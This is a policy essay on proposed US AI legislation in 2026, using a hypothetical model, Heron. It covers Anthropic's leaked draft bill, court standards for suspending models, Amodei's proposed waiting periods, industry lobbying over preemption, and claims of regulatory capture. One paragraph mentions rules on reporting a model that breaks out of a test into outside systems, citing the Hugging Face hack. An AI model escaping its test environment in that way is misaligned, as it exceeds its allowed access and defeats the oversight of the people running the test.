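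Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. The judge would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, quoted by thezvi in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, reads the draft as also requiring the department to show that no alternative would prevent the catastrophe. He objects that it does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

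Under this bill, Heron's developer would know in advance which department could act, which court would decide and how large the danger had to be. It would not lose Heron over fraud, biased answers or a risk to 20 people.

However, until courts had decided a few cases, neither the developer nor the department could predict how a judge would interpret "imminent". If Heron can guide a novice through making a pathogen, one judge might find the danger imminent as soon as the public can use the model. Another might want evidence that someone is planning an attack, which the government may not have until it is too late.

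Making an order harder to get could lead the developer to delay a safeguard. In the version of the investment example in which a missing safeguard takes Heron off the market, building the filter early costs $60 million, while waiting has an expected cost of $150 million times the chance of an order. At a 50% chance, that is $75 million, so the developer builds early. If the conditions for an order cut the chance to 30%, the expected cost falls to $45 million and the developer waits. The public would then be less protected, even though the developer would know the procedure better than before.

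It is also unclear how much the bill would protect developers from sudden suspension. It would bar other federal agencies from halting a model, but the Commerce Department suspended Fable 5 using export controls. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* includes a written statement from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, that the bill would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. If he is right, Heron's developer could win in court and then receive a letter like the one sent to Anthropic.

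There is a reasonable case for making the power hard to use. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, thinks the bill is too weak but accepts that someone who takes safety seriously might limit emergency powers that a president could use against a company he disliked. Anthropic could also lose a great deal from a sudden halt. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece, cites reports that the company has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade and cannot cancel about 80% of it. On those figures, it would owe roughly $414 billion even if its best model were off the market.

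thezvi would let the government take a model down first and argue about it in court soon afterwards, because some AI disasters would be irreversible. Anthropic's June framework contained a version of this, in which an emergency order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. That seems better than the October draft for both purposes. Officials could act before a disaster, and Heron's developer would know the longest time it could lose to an unjustified order.

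The October draft is stricter than existing law in some ways. A court could halt a model that a developer uses only internally, and developers would have to report a model that breaks out of a test and gets into outside systems. This reporting rule would cover incidents like the Hugging Face hack, which a California official had said did not need to be reported under SB 53.

The draft is also unusually rigid because, as Hashim notes, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so any change would need a new act of Congress. Developers would find such a law easy to plan for. But Anthropic changed its threshold for AI research three times between February and July 2026, which is a strong argument against fixing the details in a statute.

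### The requests of 30 November

About six weeks after the leak, Amodei asked for much more. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he wanted developers to assess risks before training a model and before using it internally, not just before selling it. He also wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, and independent evaluators to work inside each company with the same access as employees. The law would limit how far AI could speed up its own development, and would either cap the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable or ban models above certain levels of ability unless they had the right safeguards. Amodei preferred the ban, with a regulator setting the levels.

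To limit AI's part in its own development, he proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more powerful model could help build its successors. Under Anthropic's own 14-day rule, a model that finished training on 1 March could start work on the next model on 15 March. Under the proposed law, it would have to wait until 30 April or 30 May, and the regulator could extend the period. Its developer could plan around the minimum wait but not the maximum, and would need to know how much better than its predecessor the model had to be for the rule to apply. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks even these waits are too short, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

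Amodei wants a law because voluntary measures do not cover every company. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), while Anthropic was preparing to wait. The evaluators inside each company could matter as much as the waiting period because they could detect cheating early, which is necessary for restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

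Amodei also wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. This would leave Heron's developer less sure of what California might add, so a company that cared only about predictability would not ask for it. His request is some evidence that he wants strict rules as well as clear ones, though an essay commits Anthropic to much less than a bill would.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object that nobody knows how to reliably tell which future models will be dangerous. They fear that companies would carry on much as before, with official approval. If they are right about the tests, predictable reviews could still give the public false confidence in Heron.

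Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their essay a few hours after Amodei's. They proposed limiting how far AI may surpass people and raising that limit as safety methods improved. To reach each new level, a company would have to show that it had protected against that level's risks, starting by showing that people could see and understand what the model was doing. They wanted the industry to agree on common safety rules so that cautious companies would not lose out. But UA.News points out that they did not explain what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

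OpenAI suggested measuring a model's intelligence by its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model has when predicting the next piece of text. A lower figure is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate it differently. For example, a perplexity of 16 per word equals 4 per half-word, so a company that divides text more finely can report a lower figure for an equally good model. A regulator could require a single method, but perplexity would still not show whether Heron could help make a pathogen or whether its filter worked.

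### Resistance to binding rules

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that on 14 September Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". His question is fair, but one possible answer is that the rules AI companies propose would not bankrupt them. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation. In June, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) had already described the White House as sceptical of any strict requirements on companies.

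This opposition makes developers' requests weaker evidence of what they want, because a company can safely ask for a strict law if it expects the president and Congress to refuse. The November requests are slightly better evidence than the September ones because the Democrats had by then won both houses, which made a law more likely, although Trump could still veto it.

Meta, which had refused to sign the EU Code, put $65 million into the midterm elections as part of its political campaign on AI and then withdrew $25 million, according to a report that thezvi quotes. thezvi describes this as spending against regulation. Meta may have softened its position or decided that the spending was not working.

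xAI took one state to court. It sued Colorado in April 2026 to block the state's AI Act, and the Justice Department joined the case against the law two weeks later, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Its founder, Elon Musk, nonetheless supported Amodei's call in September to slow the frontier. The two positions are compatible, because Colorado's law is mainly about discrimination in decisions such as hiring, not catastrophes. xAI had drawn a similar line in Europe when it signed only the Code's chapter on safety and security.

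### What the companies lobbied for

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in its June 2026 blueprint it treated the law as part of the foundation for federal legislation. This change came before the Hugging Face hack in July, so the hack cannot explain it. OpenAI may have decided that the law was useful, or it may have preferred one national version to many state ones once it had failed to stop the law. In August, OpenAI asked California to cover incidents during testing, which is better evidence of a change of mind because it would have added to the company's own duties. But by then OpenAI was under public pressure over the hack and had good reason to look cooperative.

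Amodei says Anthropic helped to pass SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Supporting the first two probably required little sacrifice from the company. When he called for a federal transparency standard in June 2025, he said Anthropic already published the information the standard would require, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. Transparency laws can still improve safety by making less careful rivals publish the same information and by making it harder for Anthropic to stop publishing it.

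Anthropic's position on preemption is harder to reconcile with its lobbying. In the same 2025 article, Amodei opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws because there was no federal plan to replace them. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the company asked Congress not to override state laws without a "rigorous" federal one. Its October draft would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature, argued that the draft was weaker than the June framework and, in places, weaker than state law, so by Anthropic's own test it should not have overridden any state laws.

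Calvin thinks one provision of the draft was meant to stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model to prevent a catastrophe. Around the time of the leak, eight states were suing OpenAI for a court order barring further tests of advanced models until the company had adequate safeguards. The provision would give a developer facing such a suit a great deal of certainty, but it would also remove one of the few existing ways for the public to stop a model.

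Cimino replied that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. He also wrote that the draft left out some things the company wanted, partly because ideas such as those in Amodei's September essay were too new to put into legal language. On preemption, he said Anthropic was taking into account that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass a law that did not limit state or federal regulation. Such allowances are normal in lobbying, but they mean outsiders cannot take either the draft or the essays as a full account of what Anthropic would accept.

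Punchbowl's sources said three senators from both parties were close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*. Anthropic reportedly wanted companies to disclose their risks publicly and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions. As in the previous negotiation, the company supported rules about openness but wanted to limit the government's power to stop a model.

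Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. That figure does not show what the lobbyists asked for. Bullock liked Amodei's November essay but argued that Anthropic must now be judged on its actions, since the only federal bill it had promoted did none of what the essay proposed. He predicts that the company will keep opposing strong bills, while Amodei has promised that passing as much of his plan as possible will be one of his top priorities. Anthropic's response to any bill that follows the essay would test both the prediction and the promise.

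### Who could afford the rules

David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its regulation to serve itself. Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of the AI video start-up Argil, made a similar charge after Amodei's November essay. He argued that rules only companies with large legal teams can follow would let the largest developers shut out everyone else. He also asked who would control the officials who could shut down a model.

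The usual reply is that small companies are exempt. Under Anthropic's June framework, a start-up that earns $40 million a year and spends $200 million on research would have no duties, no matter how powerful its model was. The exemption addresses most of Le Pogam's complaint about cost, but it creates a safety problem if the start-up's model can help make a pathogen.

Thresholds also don't help a company that is about to cross them. Khan compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint to a tollbooth at the entrance to the frontier. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a developer earning $500 million would spend 4% of its revenue on it, while one earning $50 billion would spend only 0.04%. The smaller developer might limit its growth or sell itself to a rival. Congress could reduce this effect by phasing in the duties or paying for the evaluations, and Anthropic's framework suggests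 government funding for evaluators.

A duty to test before release would apply to developers that publish their weights as it would to any other developer of their size. But after release, Khan notes, they cannot observe incidents on other people's computers, so they would have little to report. A court order would come too late if thousands of people had already downloaded Heron. Rules that rely on monitoring and suspension therefore burden these developers less than their closed rivals, which is the opposite of what the capture argument predicts. Such rules also protect the public less when weights are published.

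Capture can also produce rules that are too easy for the large companies, and exempting small firms does not prevent that. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop some of its measurements with the developers it measures. Anthropic's draft would let developers choose and pay their evaluators, who would not need a licence. Bullock expects such evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. As a remedy, Anthropic had suggested in June that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in important cases. Khan thinks the government could do the assessments itself, because the United States has only about five frontier developers.

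The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that this is regulatory capture. According to UA.News's summary, he argues that real capture happens slowly and mostly in private, while the debate over AI is public and most people distrust the industry. Critics read Anthropic's draft within days and the company promised to revise it, which supports his argument, but the critics could read the draft only because someone leaked it.

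The laws passed so far give more support to the criticism that the rules are too weak than to the criticism that they are unaffordable. CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Companies' influence may explain this, but legislators may also have trusted methods already in use.
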